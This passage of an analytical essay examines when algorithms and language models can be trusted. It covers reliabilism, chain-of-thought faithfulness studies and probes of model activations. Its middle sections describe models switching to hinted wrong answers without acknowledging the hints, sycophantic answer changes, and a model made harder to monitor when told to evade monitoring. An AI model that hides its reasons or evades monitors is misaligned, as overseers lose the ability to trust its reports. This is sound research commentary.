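Humphreys also rejected reliabilism for algorithms. He objected that a single gross error can destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability, even if it barely changes the success rate (reported in Durán 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). The failure of the Ariane 5 rocket is an example. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a velocity too large for a 16-bit number, and the rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

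Suppose two systems each answer 10,000 questions about drug pairs with 99% accuracy. A needless warning does one unit of harm, and calling a dangerous pair safe does 1,000.

| | Cautious system | Reckless system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Needless warnings | 100 | 90 |
| Dangerous pairs called safe | 0 | 10 |
| Total harm | 100 | 10,090 |

The reckless system does about 100 times as much harm, which accuracy can't show. A short test might not show it either, since the system would make no dangerous errors on about 61% of 500-question tests.

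A reliabilist can accept all this and weight errors by their severity. But Humphreys also thinks a serious enough error casts doubt on whether the system "truly knows" its subject. One way to make sense of this is to treat the error as evidence about the process. Suppose 5% of systems with good records have a hidden fault that makes them call a dangerous pair safe once in 1,000 answers, while sound systems do so once in 100,000. A faulty system is about 37 times as likely as a sound one to make exactly one such error in a test of 1,000 answers. Finding one therefore raises the probability of a hidden fault from 5% to 66%, although it lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

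Durán's defence separates random errors from systematic ones. If an error doesn't recur when someone reruns the algorithm under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and users can keep their trust in the algorithm. This test works for a passing hardware fault but not for a language model, whose answers vary by design. If a model gives a dangerous answer on one run in 20, two further runs will both be harmless 90% of the time. Users would then put the error down to bad luck and keep trusting a model that gives one patient in 20 a dangerous answer.

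For systematic errors, Durán proposes a different response to each kind of failed indicator:

- An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition system that works on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks, so users should suspend their trust until the original conditions return or someone adapts the system.
- An indicator may be wrong, like the facial measurements in Wu and Zhang's network. Users may keep it only until a better one becomes available that undermines their belief in the output.
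- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here Durán relies on scrutiny by doctors and other experts, who can overrule the system.

Durán admits these conditions probably won't cover every case, and he thinks serious errors are a problem for every theory of justification. He thinks anyone who requires an algorithm never to make one is asking for more certainty than any theory can provide.

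His advice to suspend trust when conditions change is sound, but people can follow it only if they know which conditions matter. The designers of a face-recognition system that measures the distances between eyes, nose and mouth know that masks will cause trouble. The developers of a language model didn't choose the cues it uses, so somebody has to discover them. Users of the code-reading system would have no reason to suspend their trust when the code disappeared unless they knew the system depended on it.

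### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest way to look for hidden cues. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts reasoning as faithful only if, among other conditions, the written steps affect the answer and leave out no critical cause.

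In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young used two methods to check whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search settled the clear cases and a panel of three models judged the rest. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement for the five text hints.

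| Hint | Judge model | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All 10,276 cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

As scored by the judge model, the share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. But the results depend heavily on the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of hints by one method and 98.9% by the other, and Young had no human labels to check which was more accurate.

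Some switches may also have been coincidences, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge. The model switched answers 186 times after the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to position A. If those switches were all chance, a similar number of the 650 switches after the "you gave this answer before" hint may have been chance too. Excluding that many would raise the acknowledgement rate for that hint from 35.5% to about 50%.

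An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, which they could do without giving reasons. Either way, a patient who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

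#### Is an omission unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The study mainly used three small models. When these models switched their answers after being given a hint, their reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. Replacing such reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint, so the reasoning had affected the answer.

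When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled responses to a question mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, but below 50% for the other two models. The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a user normally reads only one response. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

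Their most informative experiment took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and inserted that reasoning after the original question, without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable, so part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such reasoning is not just a story made up afterwards. But for predicting failures, the main problem is that the reasoning is incomplete. The code-reading system could write a paragraph of pharmacology that does lead to its answer, without mentioning that the code determined which paragraph it wrote.

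Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, according to studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), but a model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how faithfully the final answer followed from the reasoning. Less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80, but faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness.

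A model's written reasoning may also be becoming weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model hides its reasons in ordinary use. But OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

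### Reading the model's activations

Probes are one way to examine the process. Herrmann and Levinstein found that early probes failed on negated statements, and later work partly explains why. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified nearly every negated statement. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. A tester who chose a layer only by its score on simple facts could easily have picked one where the probe failed on negation.

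A probe can also learn wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how well a program could do without access to activations. A program that saw only the words was trained on statements that one number is larger than another. It then got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because swapping the relation makes the true statements false. Marks and Tegmark's probe of Llama-2-13B did little better, getting only 7% of these statements right. Their probe of Llama-2-70B got 55% right, which is close to guessing but far better than the program that saw only the words.

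Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes were barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting what the paper calls sycophantic lying, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

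Calling these answers lies assumes that the model still believed its original answer. The user's claim to have a doctorate in mathematics might have changed the model's belief, and the probe would then be right not to detect a lie. Still, a probe trained on all the kinds of data could detect these answers, so the activations do contain some information that distinguishes them.

Ying and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along the directions their probes had found. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while the most general direction made it slightly less confident in them. So the model may hardly use the signal that transfers best, which would then fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, reach a similar conclusion about written reasoning.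 They looked for internal concepts that a model used both when it reasoned in writing and when it answered directly, then removed them to see whether the answer became less probable. How closely the concepts matched did not reliably predict how much removing them affected the answer.

Training on varied data helps probes transfer to new questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Training on three sets raised the score on a set not used in training by 23 to 42 points in the three models for which the paper gives separate figures. But testers can confirm transfer only where they know the answers. Using a probe on a question they can't answer therefore requires the same assumption as relying on a test record, that results on the questions they could check carry over to those they couldn't.

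### Does inspection improve predictions?

The two views disagree in practice only if inspection helps to predict something that outside evidence doesn't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question in *Would this change your answer?* They searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses because the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", misled it. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30 responses.

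Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Opus saw only the conversation in one condition, and in the others it could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested, and the results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. One tool explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

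In earlier experiments, the same kinds of tool had helped investigators find hidden quirks that researchers had trained into a model. Quirks implanted by narrow training may be easier to detect than habits a model picks up naturally, so success in these experiments is weak evidence that inspection would find the warning code.

But Karvonen and colleagues compared inspection with reading one conversation, not with the behavioural test, which they used to establish the correct answer. They also let the tools read activations but not change them. For anyone who already suspects the warning code, removing it and comparing the results is a simpler test. Inspection would be most useful for suggesting cues that nobody had thought to test.

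A better experiment would give two teams the same 60 systems, all with similar test scores and with habits acquired in ordinary training. Each team would estimate the probability that each system's accuracy will fall by more than five points over the next year. The teams would have equal budgets and could run any behavioural test, but only one could also pay to read and alter activations. After a year, the organisers would compare the teams' Brier scores. If inspection improved the score by 0.05 on average, and the difference for individual systems had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average would be 0.026, so 60 systems would be just about enough to detect the advantage.

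If the inspecting team's predictions were no better, a hospital choosing between two systems with equal test records would have little reason to pay for inspection. If they were better, the hospital should pay, but it would trust the inspectors because of their record of successful predictions. A reliabilist could therefore accept the inspectors' findings as further evidence of reliability.
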